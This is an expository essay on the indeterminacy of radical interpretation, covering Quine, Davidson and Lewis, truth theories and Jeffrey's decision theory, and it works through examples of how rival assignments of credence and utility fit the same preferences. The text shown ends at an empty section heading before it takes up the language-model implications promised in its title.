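# Indeterminacy of interpretation: how theories of meaning and of choice can trade off, and what follows for the beliefs of language models

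## Truth theories, decision theories and the problem of interpreting a stranger

Radical interpretation is the task of working out what a person's sentences mean, what the person believes and what the person wants, using only evidence that can be described without already knowing any of these. The philosopher Donald Davidson introduced the term in 1973, adapting a thought experiment about translation from W. V. O. Quine, and in 1974 David Lewis posed a wider version of the problem. All three wanted to know what makes it the case that somebody means or believes one thing rather than another, and imagining an interpreter who has to work this out without help is a convenient way to ask that question. They were not offering advice to field linguists, who hardly ever start from nothing.

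Behaviour reflects meaning, belief and desire only in combination. An interpreter who changes the account of one can often adjust the account of another so that the new interpretation still fits everything the person has done. Debates about the indeterminacy of interpretation concern how far this can go, and whether anything then makes one interpretation the right one.

### The stranger with the umbrella

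Suppose a woman lives among people who don't speak her language. Whenever it rains, she looks out of the window, says "Tesk amu", picks up an umbrella and leaves. On dry days she leaves without saying this or taking the umbrella.

The obvious guess, that "Tesk amu" means that it is raining, depends on a second guess, that the speaker is expressing the belief that it is raining. Suppose "Tesk amu" instead means that the river behind the town is rising, and she wrongly believes that the river rises whenever it rains and at no other time. She would utter it on exactly the same days. An interpreter who knew either the meaning or the belief she was expressing could work out the other, but this interpreter knows neither.

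The umbrella case raises the same difficulty for a different pair, belief and desire. If she wants to stay dry, her taking the umbrella shows that she expects it to keep the rain off. If she wants to get wet, her taking it shows that she expects it to funnel water onto her head. The act is consistent with both accounts. Any interpreter would reject the second, probably rightly, but only by drawing on prior opinions about what people want and what anyone who has held an umbrella is likely to believe.

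Davidson (2004), in the posthumous essay collection *Problems of Rationality*, compares the two difficulties. A choice results from belief and desire together, and accepting a sentence results from meaning and belief together. In each case the interpreter observes only the result and must work out what each of the two unobserved factors contributed. Because belief is a factor in both cases, a mistake about what the woman believes can distort the account of her wants as well as the account of her words.

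### What a truth theory contains

On rainy days she has the attitude of holding true towards "Tesk amu", which means she accepts the sentence as true. Davidson makes this attitude the interpreter's starting point because an observer can often detect it without knowing what the sentence means. Sincere assertion is one sign of it, but Davidson remarks that sincere, literal assertion is not very common. People joke, tease and tell stories. The interpreter needs to tell, often enough, which sentences the speaker really accepts, and when.

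On the side of meaning the interpreter is trying to construct a truth theory, which is a theory that states, for every sentence of the person's language, the conditions under which it is true. The theorems have the form "S is true if and only if p", where S names a sentence of the speaker's and p is a sentence of the interpreter's own. For the woman at the window the natural candidate is:

"Tesk amu", as she utters it at a given time, is true if and only if it is raining near her at that time.

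A speaker can understand an unlimited number of sentences, so a list of such statements could never be complete. A truth theory therefore starts with a finite set of axioms about words and derives the statements from them as theorems. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Donald Davidson* gives a German example. One axiom assigns snow to "Schnee", and another specifies that a thing satisfies "ist weiss" if and only if it is white. Together with a rule for combining the two expressions, these axioms yield the theorem that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white.

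The logician Alfred Tarski devised theories of this kind for formal languages, and required that p translate S. An interpreter starting from scratch cannot use that requirement, because it presupposes knowledge of what S means. The idea of using truth to work out meaning goes back to Davidson's *Truth and Meaning* (1967). It drops the translation requirement and requires only that the theorems be true. This looks much too weak. Since snow is white and grass is green, it is true that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if grass is green, but the sentence does not mean that grass is green.

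Davidson replies that words recur. A theory that produced the grass theorem by attaching "Schnee" to grass would go wrong as soon as German speakers pointed at snow and said "Das ist Schnee". The theorems must also hold as laws, even for circumstances that never arise, and if grass stayed green while snow turned black, the German sentence would be false. This reply handles accidental matches well enough, but it is less effective against the river reading of "Tesk amu", because there the interpreter attributes the mismatch between sentence and world to the woman's beliefs. Evidence about her other sentences will count against that reading, but an interpreter can try to defend it by ascribing further odd beliefs to her.

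### Credence, utility and expected utility

The account of her choices needs numbers because people act on hunches as well as certainties. A credence is a degree of belief, usually a number from 0 to 1. A utility is a number for how much someone values an outcome, or values a proposition's being true. The zero and unit of the utility scale are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, so only the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes carry information. Here, a decision theory of a subject assigns credences and utilities to that subject and includes a rule for how they lead to choice.

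The usual rule is to choose the act with the greatest expected utility. To find the expected utility of an act, take each outcome it might have, multiply the utility of the outcome by the credence that it would come about, and add up the results. Say the woman has credence 0.8 that the rain will last through her walk. A dry walk with empty hands is worth 10 to her, a walk with the umbrella is worth 6 whatever the weather does, and a soaking is worth 0. Then:

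Take the umbrella: 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 6 = 6

Leave it behind: 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 10 = 2

So she takes the umbrella. An interpreter has to reason in the other direction, from the act to her credence. With these utilities, taking the umbrella is the better act whenever her credence in lasting rain is above 0.4. But if she hates carrying things, so that a walk with the umbrella is worth only 1, taking it makes sense only if her credence is above 0.9. Whether the act is evidence of a mild suspicion or of near certainty therefore depends on what the interpreter assumes about her tastes.

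Davidson makes the point with a climber who wants a view into the next valley. One mountain is easy but may not give the view; the other is harder but certainly will. If the climber values the harder mountain exactly halfway between success and failure on the easier one, then choosing the easier one shows that the climber thinks success there more likely than not. This inference depends on knowing how the climber values the outcomes. Early in the twentieth century, Frank Ramsey had found a way to recover both credences and utilities from a sufficiently rich and orderly set of preferences, so neither has to be known in advance. Davidson objects that theories like Ramsey's take it as known which propositions the subject is choosing between, and the radical interpreter does not know this. People find it out largely by understanding what the subject says, and the truth theory was supposed to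 supply that understanding.

### From Quine's translator to Lewis's Karl

Quine had reached a version of this problem without decision theory. In *Word and Object*, Quine (1960) argues that people learn language entirely from publicly available cues, so meanings can be compared only by people's dispositions to respond to what others can also observe. His test case is radical translation, in which a linguist meets a speaker of a wholly unknown language. A rabbit runs past, the speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Lo, a rabbit" as a first hypothesis. The linguist then tries the word out on other occasions, and the only evidence is when the speaker assents or dissents.

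A rival linguist who writes down "Lo, an undetached rabbit part" will do exactly as well, since a rabbit never appears without its parts. Pointing at the ear, then at the foot, and asking whether this gavagai is the same as that one does not settle the matter. The speaker answers yes, which fits both translations, because the rival can take the phrase that the first linguist translates as "is the same as" to mean "is part of the same rabbit as". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* reports that philosophers still disagree about whether a more ingenious question could decide between the two translations.

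Quine thought a more general argument was stronger. If two theories of the world agree in every observation sentence but differ in their theoretical parts, two linguists who both accept the first theory may still disagree about which theory the speaker holds, because the speaker's assents and dissents to observation sentences fit both. Here the rival translations differ over whole sentences, and a sentence may be true on one translation and false on the other.

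Davidson's papers of 1973 and 1974 also start with a stranger, but his interpreter states the truth conditions of the stranger's sentences, instead of pairing them with other sentences as Quine's linguist does. Quine took the relevant causes to be stimulations of the speaker's sense organs, while Davidson took them to be external things such as rain and rabbits. Davidson also allowed the interpreter to use the attitude of holding a sentence true, whereas Quine allowed only assent and dissent. Holding true is a psychological attitude, but knowing that a speaker holds a sentence true does not reveal what the speaker believes. In the later version of Davidson's theory, the interpreter solves for meanings, beliefs and desires together, and holding true is replaced by the attitude of preferring one sentence to be true rather than another.

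The interpreter needs a principle of charity, which requires interpreting a person as largely rational and largely right, given the person's evidence. Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, considers a crude version in which the interpreter ascribes his own beliefs to the person wherever possible. He prefers a version that also ascribes the errors the interpreter would have made with the same evidence and training. For the woman at the window, charity favours the rain reading, because she can see the rain and, as far as we know, has no reason to hold a mistaken theory of the river. If she had grown up where every shower brought a flood, the river reading would be harder to dismiss.

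Stalnaker writes in *Lewis on Intentionality* that Lewis's paper began as a response to Davidson. The clearest difference between them is in the evidence they give the interpreter. Davidson's interpreter knows what the speaker does and which sentences the speaker accepts, in observable surroundings. Lewis's interpreter knows all the physical facts about a man named Karl, including his movements and speech, every particle and field in his body, his whole physical history, and what he would have done had things gone differently. The data do not include what Karl believes, wants or means, or even which sentences he holds true. Lewis treats Davidson's problem as the part of this larger problem that remains once the interpreter knows Karl's beliefs as Karl would put them in his own language. He adds that this part might be severely indeterminate by itself even though the larger problem has a fairly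 determinate solution, because the larger problem includes constraints that Davidson's leaves out. So if two truth theories fit one speaker's accepted sentences equally well, that does not count against Lewis's view without further argument.

Lewis also says that he uses the all-knowing interpreter to dramatise a question about what determines the facts about Karl, rather than how anyone could find them out. He asks, "how do the facts determine these facts?" His answer is that something counts as a person's system of beliefs, desires and meanings if it more or less conforms to the common-sense principles that connect these with one another and with behaviour and perception. This is a form of interpretationism, the view that a person has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the best interpretation of that person ascribes them. Davidson's version emphasises rationality. He thinks there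 are no beliefs or desires to describe outside a roughly rational pattern.

A tie between two interpretations matters more if interpretationism is true. Philosophers call interpretation underdetermined when the evidence does not settle which interpretation is right. They call it indeterminate when there is no fact about which is right, so that even an interpreter who knew everything would have no basis for choosing. Quine concluded that translation is indeterminate, but philosophers dispute whether equal fit with the evidence ever justifies that conclusion.

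### Changing what words refer to and changing what people believe

The rabbit and its parts illustrate what Quine called the inscrutability of reference, which is only part of the problem. Davidson has a tidier example, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. On one truth theory, "Rome" refers to Rome and "is a city in Italy" applies to cities in Italy. On another, "Rome" refers to an area a hundred miles south of Rome, and the predicate applies to areas a hundred miles south of cities in Italy. The second theory makes "Rome is a city in Italy" true exactly when the first does, because the two shifts cancel. The same method works for every other sentence containing these words, provided the interpreter keeps to one scheme throughout.

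Shifts of this sort don't change the truth conditions of whole sentences, so they give no reason to revise our account of what the speaker takes the world to be like. On a fine enough way of counting beliefs, a belief about Rome and a belief about a region south of it are different, but the two would be true in the same circumstances and would support the same actions.

Suppose a speaker applies the word "blue" to emeralds. An interpreter can take the speaker to mean green by "blue" and to believe, correctly, that emeralds are green. Or the interpreter can take the word at face value and ascribe the false belief that emeralds are blue. Davidson holds that either will do if the interpreter adjusts the rest of the interpretation to fit. Unlike in the previous case, the choice affects both what the speaker believes and whether the speaker's sentence "That emerald is blue" is true. What follows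 concerns this kind of indeterminacy, extended to desires. Lewis thinks it hopeless to deny that the truth conditions of whole sentences leave the meanings of their parts unsettled, and he sets that indeterminacy aside. But he proposes to "hold the line" against indeterminacy in beliefs, desires and the truth conditions of sentences.

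## Davidson's method for inferring meanings, beliefs and desires together

In a 1978 lecture, published in 1980, Davidson extended the interpreter's task to include desire as well as meaning and belief. He proposed that the interpreter work out meanings, credences and utilities together from one kind of evidence, namely which of two sentences the subject would rather have true. The interpreter records these preferences before understanding either sentence. Davidson called the result a unified theory of thought, meaning and action, and developed it in further papers, notably in 1985 and 1990.

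Davidson changed the evidence because holding a sentence true had two shortcomings. First, an interpreter who records only whether a speaker accepts a sentence cannot tell how strongly one sentence supports another, and Davidson thinks the meanings of more theoretical words depend on that. Second, acceptance has no direct connection with action. An interpreter cannot tell that the woman at the window accepts "Tesk amu" without assuming something about her purposes in saying it, so the evidence already depended on assumptions about her desires.

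The procedure has five steps:

1. Observe, for many pairs of sentences, which one the subject would rather have true.
2. Search these preferences for the connective that means "not both", and use it to identify the other logical connectives.
3. Apply Richard Jeffrey's decision theory to obtain a credence and a utility for every sentence.
4. Read off which sentences the subject holds true, or at least has high credence in, and in what circumstances.
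5. Use the principle of charity to choose a truth theory that makes sense of those attitudes.

Davidson wants to show that preferences among sentences contain enough structure to support an interpretation. A step in his method can therefore be tedious or impractical, as long as the preferences contain the information it needs.

### Why Davidson gave up Ramsey's gambles

Ramsey's method uses gambles of the form "you get A if C happens, and B if it doesn't". Suppose a man prefers A to B and does not care for its own sake whether C happens. If he is indifferent between this gamble and the one with the prizes swapped, he must think C as likely as not. The interpreter can then use C to build a scale of utilities, because any prize the man values as much as this gamble has a utility halfway between those of A and B. Once the interpreter knows the man's utilities, he can infer the man's other credences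 from his choices among other gambles.

To run this test, an experimenter has to describe the gambles, and Flaten (2020), in *Toward a formal representation of radical interpretation*, distinguishes two problems with doing so. The first is that wording affects choice. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When told that the first programme would certainly save 200 people, 72 percent of 152 respondents chose it over a one-in-three chance of saving everybody. When told that 400 people would certainly die under it, only 22 percent of 155 respondents chose it, although the outcomes were the same.

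A careful experimenter might avoid the wording problem. The second problem is fatal to the project, because describing a gamble to the subject requires knowing the subject's language. Davidson adds that a gamble involves a usually causal connection between an event and a prize, as in "if the coin lands heads, you win a horse." He sees no satisfactory way to tell that someone has grasped such a connection except by talking with them.

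### Jeffrey's formula

Jeffrey's theory has no need of gambles as a separate kind of thing. A person has credences in propositions and also values propositions, and the element of risk comes from the fact that a proposition can be true in several ways, some better than others. Write cr(s) for the subject's credence in s, and des(s) for its desirability, which is Jeffrey's word for the utility of a proposition. If the subject gives no credence to s and t being true together, and some credence to "s or t", then:

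des(s or t) = [cr(s) × des(s) + cr(t) × des(t)] / [cr(s) + cr(t)]

The desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the ways it could be true, weighted by credence. In one of Davidson's examples, a man considers betting a dollar that the next card will be a club. The sentence "The agent bets one dollar" could be true with the next card a club or with it another suit. Suppose he values betting and getting a club at 5, values betting and getting another suit at −1, and thinks that if he bets there is one chance in four of a club. The desirability of the sentence is then 0.25 × 5 + 0.75 × (−1) = 0.5.

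Now let t be the negation of s. "s or not s" is a tautology, a sentence that is true whatever happens, so learning that it is true would please or disappoint nobody. Jeffrey gives it desirability 0. Since cr(s) and cr(not s) add up to 1, the formula becomes:

cr(s) × des(s) + cr(not s) × des(not s) = 0

and, provided the two desirabilities differ:

cr(s) = −des(not s) / [des(s) − des(not s)]

So a credence follows from desirabilities alone. Davidson imagines wanting two things equally strongly to be true, that there will be no nuclear war the next day and that he will find a quarter in the street. The desires can be equal because desirability here measures how much he would pay to be certain that a sentence is true, and he is already almost certain of peace. The negations of the two sentences, however, differ greatly in desirability. Suppose both sentences have desirability 1, nuclear war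 has −999, and not finding a quarter has −0.01. The formula then gives a credence of 0.999 in peace and about 0.01 in finding the quarter.

The interpreter starts with only the subject's comparisons between sentences and has to derive these numbers from them. If two sentences are equally desirable, and both are preferred to a tautology, the subject must have more credence in the one whose negation is less desirable. Enough such comparisons yield numerical scales, though in Jeffrey's theory more than one assignment of credences usually fits the same preferences. Jeffrey applies his theory to propositions, which an interpreter cannot yet identify. Davidson applies it to sentences instead, so the interpreter only has to know which sentences are negations, disjunctions and tautologies.

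### Finding "not both"

A logician can use "not both" to define every truth-functional connective, meaning every connective whose effect depends only on whether the sentences it joins are true or false. For instance, "not both s and s" is the negation of s, and "not both s and not s" is a tautology.

Suppose the woman's language has a word "ko" that joins two sentences. If "ko" means "not both", then "s ko s" is the negation of s, and "t ko (t ko t)" is a tautology. By Jeffrey's formula, a sentence and its negation cannot both be better than a tautology, nor can both be worse, because their weighted average is 0. Rabinowicz, in *Preference Logic and Radical Interpretation*, shortens Davidson's test to a condition that an interpreter can check without understanding any of her words. She never prefers both s and "s ko s" to "t ko (t ko t)", and she never prefers "t ko (t ko t)" to both of them.

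Davidson arrived at this test on his third attempt. According to Rabinowicz, Davidson tried in 1978 to identify "neither ... nor" using the principle that anyone who prefers p to q must prefer not q to not p. The war and the quarter are a counterexample, because even if finding the quarter were slightly more desirable than there being no war, failing to find it would be far less bad than war. Davidson thought the principle would hold for pairs of sentences that are probabilistically independent, meaning that learning one doesn't change the credence in the other. But Isaac Levi proved that in Jeffrey's theory, preferences don't determine which pairs are independent. The restriction also seems insufficient, since most people would regard war and finding the quarter as independent.

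In Oslo in 1979, Davidson tried the exclusive "or" instead. He assumed that "exactly one of p and q" must rank between p and q, but the Swedish logician Stig Kanger showed him that it need not. In Rabinowicz's illustration, exactly one of three equally likely possibilities will come about, and they are worth 0, 2 and 3. Let p say that it is the first or the second, and q that it is the first or the third. Then p has desirability 1 and q has 1.5. But exactly one of p and q is true if the second or the third possibility comes about, which has desirability 2.5. Davidson switched to "not both" in lectures at Uppsala in 1980, where Kanger was his host, and thanked Kanger in print for the correction and for refinements to the new test.

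A connective that always produces a true sentence would also pass the new test, so in 1990 Davidson required that "s ko s" and "t ko t" differ in desirability for some s and t. Rabinowicz points out that "neither ... nor" still passes. If "ko" means "neither ... nor", then "t ko (t ko t)" is a contradiction. Jeffrey's theory leaves contradictions out of the preference ranking, so none of the woman's preferences could violate the test. Requiring that she rank some sentence at least as high as "t ko (t ko t)" excludes this reading.

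Two of Rabinowicz's other objections are harder to answer. "Ko" might mean something that is not truth-functional, such as "it is improbable that both". The test also assumes that her preferences follow expected utility, which the interpreter cannot check before identifying the connectives. She might instead rank sentences by the best or the worst way they could come true. Rabinowicz thinks Davidson could answer both objections by telling the interpreter to try the hypothesis and see whether the rest of her preferences then fit Jeffrey's axioms. That seems a fair answer, and it fits Davidson's view that an interpretation must be tested against the evidence as a whole. But it means that step 2 produces only a guess, which the interpreter has to confirm at step 3.

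### What choosing a sentence shows

So far the interpreter has taken the preferences as given. In a footnote to *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, Hattiangadi and Stefánsson ask how the interpreter could tell whether a subject chooses a sentence because she believes it or because she wants it to be true. They set the difficulty aside, but it deserves more attention. If a mother is handed two written sentences and points to the one that means "My son is well", she may be telling us how he is or what she hopes. The woman at the window gets whatever results from taking her umbrella, but the mother doesn't make a sentence true by pointing to it.

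Davidson's partial reply is that the theory will yield nothing intelligible if the interpreter starts with the wrong way of detecting preference. This is demonstrably right in one case. Suppose the mother always points to whichever sentence she considers more probable. She will then choose a tautology over any sentence she is unsure of and over that sentence's negation. Jeffrey's theory rules out this pattern, so a connective that did mean "not both" would fail the test, and the interpreter would have reason to suspect that pointing does not express preference.

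The reply is less convincing if she is inconsistent. She might point to what she believes on some topics and what she hopes on others, and an interpreter could hardly tell these cases apart without knowing what the sentences were about. Where possible, the interpreter could remove the ambiguity by offering to make true whichever sentence she picks. But she would have to understand the offer, which is the problem Davidson found with Ramsey's gambles. Rabinowicz observes that Davidson never discusses how to test for these preferences.

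### Too few sentences

For step 3, Davidson relies on a representation theorem, a proof that preferences meeting certain conditions can be described as maximising expected utility for some credences and utilities. Ethan Bolker proved the theorem for Jeffrey's theory, and it requires a very rich stock of propositions. Every consistent proposition must have a strictly stronger one that is also consistent, and every set of propositions, even an infinite one, must have a single proposition exactly as strong as all its members together.

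Rabinowicz shows, with a proof due to Sten Lindström, that the sentences of a language cannot meet both requirements. Bolker's theorem therefore needs more propositions than any language has sentences to express. If a language has only finitely many sentences that are not logically equivalent to one another, some of them will be as strong as a consistent sentence can be, which violates the first requirement. If it has infinitely many, form a collection by taking either each basic sentence or its negation. A single sentence as strong as the whole collection would settle every basic question, so no consistent sentence could be stronger, and this too would violate the first requirement.

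Rabinowicz concludes that Davidson's project is "doomed from the start", and Hattiangadi and Stefánsson endorse the point about numbers. This conclusion may be too strong. Rabinowicz considers the reply that an approximate version of the theorem would be enough, and says only that proving one would not be trivial and that Davidson never tried. He also notes that the theorem needs the two requirements to prove that some credences and utilities fit the preferences, but not to prove how much those that fit can differ. An interpreter who has already found credences and utilities that fit does not need a proof that they exist. But Davidson wanted to establish in advance that preferences with the right pattern are enough for an interpretation, and he had no theorem that established this for sentences.

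### From credences to a truth theory

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson take Davidson to need a definite set of sentences that the subject holds true, because the principle of charity applies to those sentences. The obvious way to define the set is to include every sentence in which the subject's credence reaches some threshold, say 0.99, but lotteries are a problem for any such rule. Someone facing a lottery with a thousand tickets and one winner may have credence 0.999 that ticket 1 will lose, and the same for every other ticket, while being certain that they won't all lose. Under the rule, this person holds true each of a thousand sentences but rejects their conjunction. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson add that the threshold might vary with context, and that the subject's preferences don't determine where it lies.

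They also point out that different assignments of credences can fit the same preferences. If one assignment gives a sentence 0.6 and another gives it 0.4, and the threshold for holding a sentence true is about 0.5, then the subject holds it true on the first assignment but not on the second. The interpreter then applies the principle of charity to different data depending on the assignment.

Davidson's own interpreter can largely do without a threshold, because the account relies on how credences vary with circumstances. The woman's credence in "Tesk amu" is close to 1 when she stands in a downpour, lower when she can barely see out of the window, and very low on dry days. This pattern is better evidence for the rain reading than a record of only whether she accepts the sentence. But it does not help with the 0.6 and the 0.4, because the interpreter must have her credences before seeing how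 they vary.

Once the interpreter knows the subject's credences, he can interpret the rest of the language. He identifies words such as "all" and "some" from patterns of inference, and the identity sign from the fact that anyone who accepts "a = b" and "a is F" will also accept "b is F". Sentences about rain, horses or coffee come next, because observable events raise and lower the subject's credence in them. More theoretical sentences come last, and the interpreter works out their meaning from what the subject counts as evidence for them. If the subject's credence in "Tesk amu" rises when she accepts a sentence that seems to mean that there is a patter on the roof, this supports the rain reading, although someone defending the river reading can reinterpret the second sentence too.

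Davidson relies on charity to limit such manoeuvres, and he gives some kinds of agreement priority over others. Agreement about laws usually matters more than agreement about particular cases, and agreement about what anyone can see matters more than agreement about what is hidden. He extends charity to values as well. The interpreter has to work out what the subject wants from what causes those wants, which requires assuming that the same things generally make both of them want much the same. Davidson admits that these principles are vague. He could at least aim for proofs at steps 2 and 3, but the choice of a truth theory depends on the interpreter's judgement of what it would be reasonable to think and want.

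### Propositions as a scale of measurement

In the late 1970s and early 1980s, several philosophers, including Davidson, began to compare reports of belief with measurements, as *Measurement-Theoretic Accounts of Propositional Attitudes* (2011) recounts. Saying that a rod is two metres long relates it to a number, which is useful because relations among numbers match relations among rods. On this view, saying that someone believes it is sunny relates that person to a proposition, which is useful for a similar reason.

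Decision theory measures the same mental state twice, with a proposition and with a number. *Decision theory, propositional measurement, and unified interpretation* (2014) asks how the two assignments are related and treats Davidson's unified theory as a failed answer. Its replacement treats linguistic meaning, mental content and action together as matters of measurement, and builds on Leonard Savage's decision theory instead of Jeffrey's. Savage separates states of the world from outcomes, and treats an act as a rule that assigns an outcome to each state. Davidson had objected to Ramsey that the interpreter does not yet know what the subject takes the options to be. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson raise a version of this objection against Savage, because the theorist draws up the lists of states, outcomes and acts, and the subject may not divide things up in the same way. An account built on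 Savage's theory can replace Davidson's only if it can explain how an interpreter would discover the subject's own divisions.

Carr argues in *Subjective Probability and the Content/Attitude Distinction* that if propositions are a scale of measurement, the line between the content of a mental state and the attitude towards it is largely arbitrary. This also makes it less clear what an interpreter is trying to separate. For example, if a forecaster is fairly confident of rain, one theorist might ascribe a credence of 0.8 that it will rain, and another might ascribe full belief that rain is 80 percent probable. For Carr, the choice depends on which description is more useful to a theory, and no empirical discovery would settle it. If Carr is right, two interpreters can ascribe different credences and contents without disagreeing about the person being interpreted.

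## How rival interpretations compensate and fit the same behaviour

Carr's forecaster may be in a single state of mind that theorists describe in two ways. Many rival interpretations are harder to reconcile, because they disagree about which of two events a person thinks more likely, or about what she hopes will happen. They can still fit the same behaviour, because an interpreter who attributes different credences or meanings to her can compensate by also attributing different utilities or a different rule for choosing.

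### Credence against utility

A farmer thinks her harvest may be excellent, good, poor or a failure. Her credences in these four outcomes are 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, and her utilities for them are 2, 1, −1 and −2. In Jeffrey's theory, the desirability of a tautology is the average utility weighted by credence, which here is 0.

A rival interpreter picks a number c and revises these figures with two formulas. In them cr and des are the original credence and desirability of a sentence, and cr′ and des′ are the revised ones:

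cr′(s) = cr(s) × [1 + c × des(s)]

des′(s) = des(s) / [1 + c × des(s)]

Setting c to 0.2 gives the following figures:

| Harvest | Credence | Utility | Revised credence | Revised utility | Credence × utility, on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 0.2 | 2 | 0.28 | 1.43 | 0.4 |
| Good | 0.3 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.3 |
| Poor | 0.3 | −1 | 0.24 | −1.25 | −0.3 |
| Failed | 0.2 | −2 | 0.12 | −3.33 | −0.4 |

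The farmer thinks a poor harvest is more likely than an excellent one on the original figures, while on the revised figures she thinks an excellent one is more likely and dreads failure more. But both sets of figures yield the same preference between any two sentences about the harvest.

The revised credences still add up to 1, because their total change is c times the average utility, and the average utility is 0. In each case the formulas multiply the credence and divide the utility by the same number, so the product of the two stays the same, which is enough for Jeffrey's averaging formula to hold for the revised figures. For example, "excellent or good" has desirability 0.7 / 0.5 = 1.4 on the original figures and 0.7 / 0.64 = 1.09 on the revised ones, and the second formula also converts 1.4 to 1.09.

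The revision also preserves the order of preference. Suppose one sentence has desirability x and another has a lower desirability, y. Their revised desirabilities are x / (1 + cx) and y / (1 + cy). Cross-multiplying reduces the comparison to x + cxy against y + cxy, and the first is still larger because x is greater than y. This step requires 1 + cx to be positive for every desirability x, a condition that also prevents any credence from becoming negative.

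Bolker's equivalence theorem, which Jeffrey includes in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), describes this freedom. Elliott (2021) writes in *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation* that preferences in Jeffrey's theory fix credences and utilities only up to a "fractional linear transformation". If the tautology keeps its desirability of 0, the interpreter can choose only c and the unit of utility.

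The choice of c can greatly affect the farmer's credences. Her utilities run from −2 to 2, so c can be anything between −0.5 and 0.5, and her credence in a good or excellent harvest anything between 0.15 and 0.85. More extreme utilities narrow the range. If she gives a tiny credence to some disaster with utility −20, c must stay below 0.05, and her credence in a good or excellent harvest cannot go much above 0.53. It can still fall almost to 0.15, because the lower limit depends on the best outcome she considers, not the worst.

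The man who wanted peace and a quarter is a more alarming case. He had credence 0.999 in no nuclear war the next day, with utility 1 for peace and −999 for war. Setting c to −0.4 reinterprets him as having credence 0.4 in nuclear war the next day and regarding it as only about one and a half times as bad as peace is good. His preferences stay the same, provided that nothing he thinks possible has a utility of 2.5 or more.

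Demski, in *Probability is real and value is complex*, pictures the transformation geometrically and credits the idea to Scott Garrabrant. Each proposition is an arrow whose horizontal length is the person's credence in the proposition and whose height is that credence multiplied by the utility. The greater the arrow's slope, the more the person wants the proposition to be true. The formulas above move the tip of each arrow sideways in proportion to its height. This changes the credences but keeps the arrows in the same order of slope, as long as they all still point to the right. Demski rotates the arrows instead, which also preserves their order.

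In Demski's example, a traveller stands at a fork. Either a rich city lies to the left and bandits to the right, with utilities 1 and −1, or a swamp lies to the left and a pleasant village to the right, with utilities −0.5 and 0.5. She hasn't yet decided which way to go, and she gives each of the four combinations of path and landscape a credence of 0.25. Going left has an expected utility of 0.25 and going right −0.25, so she goes left.

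If c is −0.5, left is still better, by 0.29 to −0.22. But on the revised figures she treats her choice as evidence about the landscape. Her credence that the city lies to the left is 2/7 given that she goes left and 2/3 given that she goes right. Few people think their choice of path is a sign of what lies at the end of it. An interpreter could reject the revised figures if he were entitled to assume that the traveller doesn't think so, but her preferences don't justify that assumption.

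### What stays fixed, and what would settle the rest

Some credences stay the same whatever the value of c. If the farmer has no stake in the toss of a coin, "heads" has desirability 0 and the formula multiplies her credence in it by 1. The formula also preserves the ratio of her credences in two equally desirable propositions, because it multiplies both credences by the same number.

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson overlook this in one of their examples. They compare two propositions about a woman called Karla: that she will have a successful career and it will snow in London in December 2020, and that she will have a successful career and it will snow in Copenhagen that month. They say that her preferences leave open which of these she thinks more likely. But the example works only if Karla would rather have snow in one city than in the other. If she doesn't care where it snows, the two propositions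 are presumably equally desirable, and every interpretation that fits her preferences ranks them in the same order of likelihood.

Their general conclusion survives, because Jeffrey's full theory has infinitely many propositions, and any two rival credence functions must rank some pair of them differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* includes this point. Suppose two credence functions rank every proposition in the same order. Divide the possibilities into a hundred parts to which one function gives equal probability. The other function must also give them equal probability, so each part gets 0.01 on both. Any other proposition then falls between the same two hundredths on both functions. Finer divisions shrink the possible difference to zero, so two functions that give the same order must be identical.

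Only c is missing, so a single independent fact could determine it. If the interpreter somehow knew that the farmer's credence in a good or excellent harvest was 0.5, c would have to be 0. Knowing only that she thinks an excellent harvest less likely than a poor one would limit c to values below one seventh.

Watching her learn does not provide such a fact. Under conditionalisation, the standard rule for learning, she drops the possibilities that the new evidence excludes and scales up her credences in the others in proportion. If the farmer learns that the harvest has not failed, her credences in an excellent, good and poor harvest become 0.25, 0.375 and 0.375 on the original figures, and about 0.32, 0.41 and 0.27 on the revised ones. Each interpreter keeps the utilities he started with for these three cases, so they still agree about her preferences.

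The best evidence is probably the past harvests she has seen. If two of the last ten were excellent and three were poor, she ought to have roughly the original credences. But the record supports attributing them to her only if the interpreter assumes that she has learned sensibly from it.

### How a change in credence changes the truth theory

Davidson's procedure assigns credences before meanings, so a different choice of c can lead to a different truth theory. Suppose the farmer holds a sentence true when her credence in it is at least 0.6. Her credence in the sentence that says the harvest will be good or excellent is 0.64 on the revised figures and 0.5 on the original ones, so she holds it true only on the revised figures.

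Hattiangadi and Stefánsson use two sentences. One credence function gives the first sentence 0.6 and the second 0.4, and another function reverses these values. If the threshold for acceptance is about 0.5, an interpreter who tries to make as many accepted sentences true as possible will look for a truth theory that makes the first sentence true and the second false if he began with the first function, and the reverse if he began with the other. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson don't give the subject's utilities, but the formulas do connect the two credence functions if one sentence is the negation of the other and the utilities are suitable.

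Suppose Red beat Blue in a match that could not end in a draw. A woman who has heard only rumours of the result speaks a language that includes the sentence "Varu denta". The interpreter knows that she would prefer the sentence to be false, and has to work out what it means.

On one decision theory, she assigns credence 0.6 and utility −2 to "Varu denta", and credence 0.4 and utility 3 to its negation. She then holds "Varu denta" true, and charity favours translating it as "Red won". On that interpretation, she is a Blue supporter who correctly thinks her team probably lost.

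Setting c to 1/6 gives her credence 0.4 in "Varu denta", with utility −3, and credence 0.6 in its negation, with utility 2. She now holds the negation true, so charity favours translating "Varu denta" as "Blue won". On this interpretation, she is a Red supporter who correctly thinks that her team probably won. Both interpretations fit her preferences and make her sensible and well informed, but they differ on what the sentence means and which team she wants to win.

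Letting her see Red lift the trophy would help. The formula multiplies credences, so a credence of 0 stays 0, and complete certainty is the same on every revision. If seeing the trophy makes her certain of "Varu denta", someone who translates it as "Blue won" has to say that she is certain of the opposite of what she has just seen. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson's problem is therefore more serious for sentences the subject remains unsure about, which include most of the theoretical sentences that Davidson leaves until last.

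### When the interpreter knows fewer preferences

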